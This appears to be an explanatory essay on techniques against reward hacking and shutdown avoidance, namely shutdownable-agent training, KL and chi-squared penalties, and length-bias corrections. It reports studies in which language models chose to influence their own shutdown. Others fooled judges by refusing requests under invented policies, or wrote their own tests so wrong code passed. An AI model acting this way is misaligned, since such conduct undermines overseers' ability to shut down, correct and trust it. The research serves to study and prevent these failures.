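Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length, where a run is everything the agent does before shutdown. Such an agent might prefer making more paperclips in ten steps to making fewer in ten steps. But it would have no preference between any ten-step run and any hundred-step run, however good or bad either was. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent lacks a preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

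Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, this agent ignores how likely each run length is. It adds up the scores it expects at each possible length and picks the action with the highest sum. Suppose the agent scores 10 if it is shut down early and 100 if it runs in full, and tampering with the button lowers either score by 1. Leaving the button alone gives 10 + 100 = 110 and tampering gives 9 + 99 = 108, so the agent leaves the button alone even if tampering would make a full run almost certain. If a full run were worth 1,000 instead, the sums would be 1,010 and 1,008 and the agent would make the same choice, so nobody has to keep adjusting an offsetting term.

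Critics of incomplete preferences point out that a series of trades can leave an agent with such preferences paying for something it could have had for free. They suggest that the agent might fill in its missing preferences to protect itself. Thornley answers that it can avoid this loss by making a plan and sticking to it, which designers could train it to do.

An offset reappears in the training. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to collect coins on small grids, each with a button that delays shutdown. An agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, its reward for a coin of value c is

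λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here m is the most that the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run start out equal, as they did with θ. The other factor discourages repetition. In it, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is 0.9. If the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds, the factor in the third is 0.9 for another long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember what it chose before, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

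On grids they had not seen, agents trained with an ordinary reward always picked one length. The randomising agents scored about 0.75 on a measure where an even split between two lengths scores 1. They also collected a larger share of the coins available at their chosen length, by 11 or 18 per cent depending on the algorithm.

A June 2026 version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests whether this training also makes language models less willing to interfere with shutdown. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs, then gave the models 500 questions of a new kind, in which a model could accept a lower score at every length to make a later shutdown more likely.

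| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

An agent that fully met Thornley's conditions would never accept that loss, so the training reduced the behaviour without removing it. In an earlier experiment with a smaller model, the rate of influencing a human overseer fell from 91 to 47 per cent. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have raised its score at every length, which suggests that it learned a cruder rule than the intended one. These models were choosing between written options, which is very different from working as an agent with a real off switch within reach.

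Thorstad objects that an agent indifferent to length loses too much, because an agent that picks its run length at random will often stop early even when a longer run would achieve far more, and there is no upper limit on the loss. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley argues that the agents can still be useful, because they would act like someone who is sure that their actions won't change their chance of dying at any moment, but nobody has tested this yet.

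Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as its theorists suppose, because an agent that cared about people would treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that continuing would do harm. But Thornley offers the proposal as a backup for when attempts to give an agent good goals have failed, and an agent like that might not care about people.

This kind of agent still has the weakness that Soares and colleagues found on the building site. Replying to a reader, one of the researchers behind *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accepted that it would build other agents if doing so helped enough at every run length, and that its preferences don't guarantee that those agents would shut down. Exact copies would share its lack of preference. The researcher added that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was building, so people would probably notice in time to step in.

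## The KL penalty in language model training

The designers had to know the exact size of the unwanted incentive to offset the bicycle's bonus or the value of staying switched on. Developers who train a language model on human preferences rarely know this, because they can't list in advance the answers their reward model overrates. The offset they commonly use instead penalizes the language model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the base model, which doesn't require identifying the errors. The reward model learned from answers much like the base model's, so its scores should be most reliable for answers of that kind.

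### What the penalty measures

For a given question, write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives the answer y, and π₀(y) for the base model's probability of the same answer. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers. It is zero when the two models agree on every probability and positive otherwise.

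Suppose a base model gives a good answer 90 per cent of the time and a hacked answer 10 per cent of the time. The KL divergence from the base model is then log(1/0.9), or 0.11, for a model that always gives the good answer, and log(1/0.1), or 2.30, for one that always gives the hacked answer. The penalty is larger for the hacked answer only because the base model gives it less often, and would be smaller if the base model gave it more often than the good answer.

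Training software works out the penalty one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the usual estimate for each token as

β × (log of its new probability − log of its base probability),

where β is the penalty's weight. A word whose probability has risen from 10 to 20 per cent costs β log 2, or about 0.69β. The reward model usually scores only the finished answer, while the penalty accumulates along the way. Developers often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target.

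### The best policy under the penalty

The model now maximizes its average reward minus β times the divergence:

Σ π(y) [R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Since R(y) equals β log e^(R(y)/β), the two terms in the bracket combine into a single logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β)) ).

Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) over all answers, and define

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes these numbers add up to 1, so π* is itself a policy. The objective becomes

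β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The model can't affect the first term, and the second is at its highest, zero, when π equals π*. The best policy therefore takes the base model's probabilities, multiplies each by e^(R/β) and rescales them. For any two answers,

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

*GARDO* (2025) uses this ratio to explain reward hacking in diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. If two samples are equally likely at the start, which one becomes more common depends only on their rewards, so an error that gives the worse sample the higher reward makes it more common than the better one.

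If the reward R is the sum of a wanted part V and an unwanted part B, the multiplier is e^(V/β) × e^(B/β). Raising β weakens both parts by the same proportion, so no value of β favours V over B.

If the good answer has V = 1 and B = 0, and the hacked answer has V = 0 and B = 2, the odds of a hack are 1/9 × e^(1/β). Removing B changes the odds to 1/9 × e^(−1/β).

| Weight β | Hacked share with B in the reward | Hacked share with B removed |
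|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 23% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 9% |
| Base model, untrained | 10% | 10% |

With B in the reward, a heavier penalty brings the hacked share down towards the base rate of 10 per cent but never below it, so the developers would have done better not to train the model. With B removed, training helps at every penalty weight, and most when the penalty is light.

The outcome depends on which answer has the higher total score. If B were 0.5, the good answer would outscore the hacked one by 1 to 0.5, and training at β = 1 would cut the hacked share to 6 per cent even with B in place. A heavier penalty would then limit an improvement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), an analysis of training against automatic checkers, makes the same point more generally, that the penalty limits how far a policy moves but not in which direction. The limit follows from the objective.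 The base model's penalty is zero, so the best policy's divergence can't exceed its gain in reward divided by β.

When a program only accepts or rejects each answer, a wrong answer that it accepts earns the same reward as a right one. The ratio of their probabilities at the optimum is therefore the same as in the base model, whatever the value of β. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, compared this prediction with ordinary training on 64 multiplication questions, using a model small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their program accepted one wrong answer to each question. In the base model, about 12.8 per cent of accepted answers were wrong.

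When each question had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so training on the other 63 questions, where that answer was rejected, made the model avoid it. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64 questions, the share rose to 16 per cent on average. Individual runs ranged from 2 to 56 per cent, but at three times the learning rate the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The best policy under the KL penalty would have kept the share at the base rate in both cases, preventing the increase but also losing the reduction, which training produced without anyone identifying the wrong answers.

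### Rare answers with enormous errors

In the two-answer example, the worst possible error is 2. A reward model that scores any text might make much larger errors on a few strange answers. The base model hardly ever gives those answers, so the penalty should discourage the trained model from giving them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty's success depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

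A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential as x grows. Incomes and stock market returns are common examples. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast.

Suppose a faulty reward model gives some answer a score of t, and training raises the probability of that answer to 10/t. This adds about 10 to the average reward, however large t is. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rare the answer was in the base model.

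| Score t | Probability after training | Divergence if the base probability was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Divergence if it was e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, gaining the same 10 points takes less and less divergence as the answer becomes more extreme, until it takes almost none, while with the light tail the divergence stays close to 10. This is because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of an answer's rarity, and the scores in a heavy tail grow faster than that logarithm.

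From this, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the base model is arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can improve it only by a vanishing amount. The reward can then grow without limit while the answers get almost no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

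Such a policy exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which would allow quality to improve. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence at a target. In their simplified picture, a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it hacks and how extreme the hacks are. Once the hacks are extreme enough, the most efficient way to gain more reward without exceeding the target is to lower the quality of ordinary answers and use the divergence for hacks.

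Bounding the reward rules out this failure, but it can also remove an agent's reason to care about extreme outcomes that matter, such as huge gains and losses in stock trading. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead changes the penalty, replacing KL with a related measure called Rényi divergence, which limits the influence of extreme scores. The paper proves that, for a class of reward tails, a fixed amount of divergence can then increase the reward by only a limited amount.

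### Light tails and the independence assumption

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the error and the true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's average quality rises without limit as the penalty weight β approaches zero. This happens because very high scores come partly from very good answers.

To find out which case applies, the researchers measured the scores of two public reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 passages written by a chat model roughly followed a bell curve, as did the Pythia model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Sampling rarely turns up extreme cases, so they also searched for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33.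 The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that producing it just 1 per cent of the time would have meant a divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

These measurements suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, although the researchers measured only total scores and couldn't search every possible string. The remaining condition is independence, which they think fails in practice. Without it, the penalty can fail even when the errors have no tail, as in the two-answer example, where B is high exactly where V is low.

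A weaker condition, that the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, isn't enough either. Suppose quality follows a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers with quality between −1 and 1 its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large errors in their favour, so choosing answers by their score leaves average quality at 0 in the limit.

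Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

### More weight, same curve

The standard measurements of this problem come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges to label the data for other reward models, the proxies. They then trained language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As the language models diverged further from the starting model, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

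With d for the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed the curve

d(a − k log d),

where a and k are constants for the particular reward model. The score falls once log d passes a/k − 1. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A developer who knew a and k could stop at the peak, but they differ between reward models. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how they depend on the amount of preference data.

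Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their setup, it could keep a model from diverging too far, as stopping training early would.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the test with newer models. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, to train a 14-billion-parameter judge, which agreed closely with it on ordinary answers. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the small judge with KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five runs ended in similar reward hacking, and the gold judge gave their answers low scores, so the researchers left the penalty out of their other experiments.

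A rough calculation with the formula for π* suggests why none of these weights helped. The training algorithm divides rewards by their spread among the answers to the same question. At β = 0.1, a one-unit advantage on that scale multiplies an answer's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Only a hack that was extremely rare in the base model would stay rare after that. A much larger β might have prevented the hacking, but it would also have prevented most of the learning.

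The same experiments show that a high gold score can hide a hack that works on both the training judge and the gold judge. When Liu and colleagues trained against a smaller judge that reasoned before it scored, the gold scores rose to nearly the maximum. They read the answers and found that the Llama model had learned to refuse the request, invent a policy that forbade it and then praise its own refusal. The gold judge accepted this even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

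### Penalizing where a policy ends up

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that the KL penalty does help, but that a different measure of change helps more. They start from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar situations. Average speed, for example, is a sensible proxy for short journeys when people drive normally. In a traffic simulator, cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the slip roads, so that traffic on the motorway ran freely while cars on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

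Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both gains in units of their standard deviation under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, compares how often the two policies reach each situation and take each action there. If designers can make the right-hand side positive, the true reward must have gone up, even though they can't measure it. Laidlaw and colleagues could not guarantee that designers can always do this. The theorem also requires that the new policy does nothing the base policy would never do.

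The new penalty differs from the usual one in two ways. First, it grows much faster. When a policy makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer contributes about 7 (log 1,000) to the average that defines KL and about 1,000 to the one that defines χ². Second, it covers the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it chooses. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy stayed close to the base policy's choices, giving slightly less insulin at each step, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement.

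They tested the penalties in five settings and report the true reward for the best weight of each kind. Higher numbers are better.

| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | **−1.15** |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | **−11.17** |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | **−47.6** |
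| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | **9.17** |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | **16.94** |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented a collapse in every setting, but in two of them it did little more than return the policy to where it started, as in the two-answer example. For a chatbot that answers a single question, the situation is just the question, so both ways of counting give the same result and only the choice between KL and χ² matters. The gain from that choice was small. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where early choices affect what happens later.

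The table overstates how well all the penalties work, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best weight. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't do that in practice. They also found that policies trained with the new penalty still reached some situations that the base policy never encountered. The penalty for this is unlimited in theory, but a second neural network estimates it, and Laidlaw and colleagues had trained that network too little for its estimates to be accurate. More training reduced the problem.

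### Penalties on gradients and prompts

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the comparison with the base model. They argue that hacks, such as an odd arrangement of brackets that happens to fool a judge, tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change to the model makes the score fall steeply. Good answers should keep most of their score under such changes. Their method therefore steers training towards flatter regions by penalizing the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters.

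They compared the methods on general instructions, with a language model judging how often each answer beat a reference answer.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | **18.5%** |
| 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | **29.2%** |
| 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | **59.2%** |

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, training with the KL penalty clearly worked better than training without it, unlike in the sweep by Liu and Yu's group. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each method and stopped training early, whereas Liu and Yu's group continued long runs until they had gone wrong.

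Ackermann and colleagues also tested a version of the KL penalty that replaces the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. The formula for π* implies that each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(R/β) again, so the best policy after ten rounds is the same as after one round with a tenth of the weight. On a summarization task, however, resets raised a one-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and no single fixed weight without resets matched that. They attribute the improvement to the path training takes, because gradients shrink late in each round. A larger model with a win rate of 82.5 per cent gained nothing from resets.

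The gradient penalty doesn't measure correctness either. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains that a small gradient means the checker's reward is insensitive to small changes in the model, which can also be true when the answer is wrong. Ackermann and colleagues accept that their method could favour a broad, flat error, although they did not see this happen. Their proof also assumes continuous actions, whereas words are discrete.

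Another approach applies the KL penalty to the question instead of the answer. A language model gives probabilities for the words of both, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a penalty on changes in the probabilities for the question only. On three tasks where ordinary training led to hacking in up to 100 per cent of cases, this penalty kept the rate below 3 per cent, with accuracy as good or better. The researchers suggest that a model learns to hack by changing how it represents the task. In support of this, they found that transferring the internal activity the question produces from one model to another could spread hacking or reduce it.

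*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a related result for coding. The researchers trained a model under an instruction to act as a programmer, while a KL penalty kept its answers under the default instruction close to the original model's. Without the penalty, in 49.8 per cent of cases the model gave a wrong solution and wrote its own test function to pass it. The penalty suppressed this hack under every instruction they tested, including the one used in training, and kept the gain in accuracy. They suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the hack, so training had fewer chances to reward it.

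That explanation would also account for the gap between these results and the formula for π*, which describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum. A hack that the model never tries can't earn a reward, even if the objective favours it. But the incentive remains, so a model that trains for longer or explores more widely might still find the hack. Neither penalty has yet been tested as broadly as the ordinary one.

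Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to keeping a model near its starting point, because doing so also suppresses valuable improvements. They alter the reward instead. Their method takes a range of rewards close to the learned one and limits how far the model could fall short of the best policy for any of them. It reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms. A more cautious method, which maximizes the lowest score that any of those rewards could give, reached 0.79.

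### Why some laboratories dropped the penalty

The penalty holds a model back most when it has to learn something the base model rarely does. Suppose the base model solves a hard maths problem once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct solution earns a reward of 1. The best policy solves it only 13 per cent of the time at β = 0.2, but 96 per cent of the time at β = 0.1. A hack that was equally rare and earned the same reward would become just as common, so β cannot be set to block the hack without also blocking the correct solution.

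If a program can check answers reliably, hacks are less of a risk and letting the model change is more useful. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind two 2025 models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo, removed the penalty for such tasks, while the team behind Kimi kept it to make training more stable. In their own experiments on school maths problems, Ackermann and colleagues trained the same models first with a rule that compared each final answer with the correct one, and then with a small language model as the judge.

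| Source of reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | **56.2%** |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | **75.7%** |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | **41.0%** |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | **67.8%** |

With the rule, the KL penalty made the smaller model less accurate and did not improve the larger one's accuracy, which supports the decision to drop it. With the judge, the larger model trained without a penalty learned to fool the judge and solved almost nothing by the end.

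## Reward models that favour long answers

Developers of language models have known for years that their reward models tend to overrate long answers. The KL penalty guards against errors that nobody has identified, whereas this error is known and involves length, which a program can measure exactly by counting words. An offset should therefore be easy to write, but developers don't know how large to make it.

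### How length gets into the reward

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three public preference datasets, then used those models to train language models. In the first dataset, people had compared answers to general questions. In the second, votes on technical forums decided which answer was better. In the third, a language model had written both the better and the worse reply in each conversation, following different instructions for each.

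| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the better answer is the longer one | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

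The researchers calculated the last row by comparing the scores of answers of similar length before and after training. On general questions, the score at a given length hardly rose, so almost all the improvement came from writing longer answers.

The preferences favoured long answers only slightly, but the reward models relied heavily on length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident about which answer was better. When it did become confident, it usually picked the longer answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Length is easy to detect, and the longer answer is the preferred one slightly more often than not, so a reward model that learns little else from noisy comparisons can still beat chance.

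The researchers also tried removing the cause by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The correlation with length disappeared on general questions, but accuracy fell from 62 to 53 per cent, little better than guessing. The correlation stayed at 0.62 on conversations. Balancing worked on the technical questions, where the language model learned to write shorter answers than it had before training. Simulated judges preferred these answers to those of a normally trained model in 57 per cent of comparisons.

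In another experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that scored an answer only by how close it came to a target length. The judges preferred the resulting models to the starting model in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of comparisons on the three collections, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for models trained on the learned rewards. The judges were language models that may favour length themselves, but this doesn't explain the whole result. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, two of the three win rates were much lower, at 48 and 52 per cent, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-trained models. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well.

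### Padding and useful detail

Some questions need long answers. A person who asks how to replace a tap washer needs all the steps. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often rate a thorough explanation above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for more detail.

Suppose that each extra 100 words adds 1 point of real quality on average, and that the reward model adds another 0.5 for length alone. The developers see only the total, 1.5 points per 100 words. If they charge 0.5, the offset is exact and useful detail keeps its value. If they charge 1.5, so that scores no longer rise with length, then 100 words of useful instructions add

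1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.

With the length penalty, an answer with all the steps scores no higher than one that leaves some out. The word count is accurate for both answers, so the error is in the size of the penalty. The scores alone aren't enough to work out how much of the 1.5 points reflects quality rather than bias. Finding out requires comparing long and short answers using judges who don't favour length.

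### A charge for every word

Singhal and colleagues tested a penalty proportional to answer length and scaled to the recent spread of rewards. On general and technical questions, training failed because the reward did not rise, and several variants of the penalty failed in the same way. On conversations, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the judges preferred the penalised model's answers to the ordinary model's in only 44 per cent of comparisons.

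Chen, Zhu and colleagues (*ODIN*, 2024) had more success with a fixed penalty per token, which improved quality at a given length. They note that the penalty needed to cancel the correlation between reward and length depends on how the two vary together, and that this relationship keeps changing as the language model learns. A penalty that is right at the start of training may therefore be wrong later.

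The bias may also be nonlinear, in which case no penalty proportional to length can cancel it at every length. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. The predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, sometimes falling slightly. Suppose the bonus for length rises in a straight line to 1 point at 100 tokens and stops there. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens cancels it exactly for answers up to that length, but subtracts 3 points from a 300-token answer to offset a bonus of 1. A penalty a third as large is right at 300 tokens but leaves two-thirds of the bonus at 100.

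### Taking length out of the reward model

Chen and colleagues' main proposal, ODIN, changes the reward model so that it produces two scores from the same internal features. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people prefer. Training pushes one score to follow length as closely as possible and the other, the quality score, to be uncorrelated with length. The developers then discard the length score and train the language model on the quality score alone. This removes the unwanted term, because the objective no longer contains a term for or against length.

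The quality score from ODIN had a correlation of −0.03 with length. Its overall accuracy was 69.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from models trained with ODIN to those from models trained with a length penalty.

The removal was less complete than the correlation suggests. On pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, accuracy rose only from 39.3 to 45.4 per cent, still below the 50 per cent expected by chance. These figures imply that the quality score picked the longer answer in about 73 per cent of all pairs, compared with about 78 per cent for the ordinary reward model and 66 per cent for the human raters. The score can have zero correlation with length across many questions and still usually favour the longer of two answers to the same question, if answers to questions that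 call for length tend to score low.

Zhao and colleagues instead use their fitted curve. They train the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They refit the curve every few steps because the bias changes. To compare methods, they had each reward model label pairs of answers and trained a language model on the labels. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are against the starting model and are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

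| Reward model | Accuracy when people preferred the longer answer | Accuracy when people preferred the shorter answer | Answer length after training (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 254 | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 227 | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 244 | 58.9% |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 174 | **62.2%** |

The fitted curve lost accuracy on pairs in which people preferred the longer answer. Zhao and colleagues argue that the reward model had only stopped using a shortcut, since a program that always chose the longer answer would get all of those pairs right. The figures support this argument, as people preferred the longer answer in 58 per cent of pairs and the corrected reward model picked it in about 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the ordinary one. But this only shows agreement with the raters, who may overrate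 length too. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a perfect reward would be uncorrelated with length.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the stricter idea that changing only an answer's length should not change its score. Testing this directly would require a version of each answer with the same content at half the length, which is hard to produce. They therefore group answers by length and, during training, penalize the reward model for any difference between the groups' score distributions. This works for a bias of any shape. But a reward model could score every group similarly and still overrate padding in particular answers, because similar distributions are necessary but not sufficient for scores to be unaffected by length.

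Making scores independent of length also removes credit for any real quality that comes with length. A conditional version reduces this risk by comparing the groups separately among preferred and rejected answers, so preferred answers can still be longer on average. Both versions gave better results than a length penalty at similar lengths.

The researchers also tested their method on other biases, with mixed effects on accuracy. In one test, they filtered film reviews so that every positive review in the training data mentioned music, which led an ordinary model to associate music with praise. The conditional version cut a measure of this bias from 13.5 to 2.9, but accuracy on reviews mentioning music fell from 74 to 56 per cent. The simpler version raised that accuracy to 88 per cent but reduced the bias only to 9.5. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy.

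### Removal and subtraction after a model has learned to hack

All of these repairs change the reward model before the language model trains on it. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with a language model that has already learned to hack its reward, and compares removing the bad part of the reward with subtracting it.

The researchers first reconstructed the reward, R, from the model's behaviour. If training multiplies an answer's probability by e^(R/β), as in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, then comparing the model's answers before and after training gives information about R. The researchers gave a network sets of five answers, one from the trained model and four from the base model, and taught it to score the trained model's answer highest. In tests with known reward models, the network's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the actual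 rewards.

They then split the reconstructed reward into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognizable patterns. Each feature adds to or subtracts from the score. They labeled a feature as hacking if it raised the score on a small set of known hacked answers and its contribution there was at least two standard deviations above its normal level. In the test on length, they found 22 such features, which covered wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists.

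The reward is now C + H, where C is the clean part and H the hacking part. Starting from the hacked model, the researchers tried four kinds of further training:

- **Removal** trains on C alone.
- **Subtraction** trains on C − ηH, where η sets the strength of the penalty.
- **A cap** trains on C while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average of H below a limit.
- **Distillation** samples 16 answers to each prompt, picks the one with the highest C − H, discards it if its H is still too high, and trains the model to imitate the rest.

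| Further training | Gold score | Proxy minus gold | Rate of longer and worse answers | Win rate at equal length | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| Removal | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% |
| Subtraction | **4.38** | **0.41** | 0.16 | 67.2% | **8.2%** |
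| Cap | 4.35 | 0.45 | **0.15** | 68.5% | 8.8% |
| Distillation | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | **71.8%** | 11.5% |

The results come from three tests. The gold scores and the gap between proxy and gold come from an artificial set-up, like the one used by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a trusted reward model replaces human judgement. The next two columns come from the test on length, and the last from a test on excessive caution.

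The length penalty reduced the gap, which is the proxy score minus the gold score, by 29 per cent, removal reduced it by 67 per cent and subtraction by 78 per cent. With subtraction, the proxy score fell by 0.59, from 5.38 for the untreated model to 4.79, and the gold score rose by 0.86.

Beigi and colleagues rank subtraction and the cap about equal, followed by removal and then distillation, and describe this order as consistent. But distillation has the highest win rate at equal length, even though it also has the highest rate of longer and worse answers among the four methods. The win rate may be a misprint, or imitating the best of 16 answers may have improved quality while leaving more padding in place.

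The formula for the best policy suggests why subtraction did better than removal. Write π₀ for the base model's probabilities, and suppose that the reconstruction is perfect, that β is the same in both rounds of training and that η is 1. The later round uses a KL penalty that keeps the model near the hacked model. Apart from rescaling, the probabilities are then

- hacked model: π₀ × e^((C + H)/β)
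- after removal: π₀ × e^((2C + H)/β)
- after subtraction: π₀ × e^(2C/β).

Removal leaves the factor e^(H/β) from the model's first training in place. If two answers are equally good apart from padding, the clean reward scores them equally, so further training on it does not push the model to change their relative probabilities. Subtraction returns those relative probabilities to their base-model values.

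In the two-answer example from the discussion of the KL penalty, with β = 1, further training on the clean part lowers the hacked share from 23 per cent to the base model's 10 per cent, while subtraction lowers it to 1.5 per cent. Training the base model on the clean part from the start gave 4 per cent.

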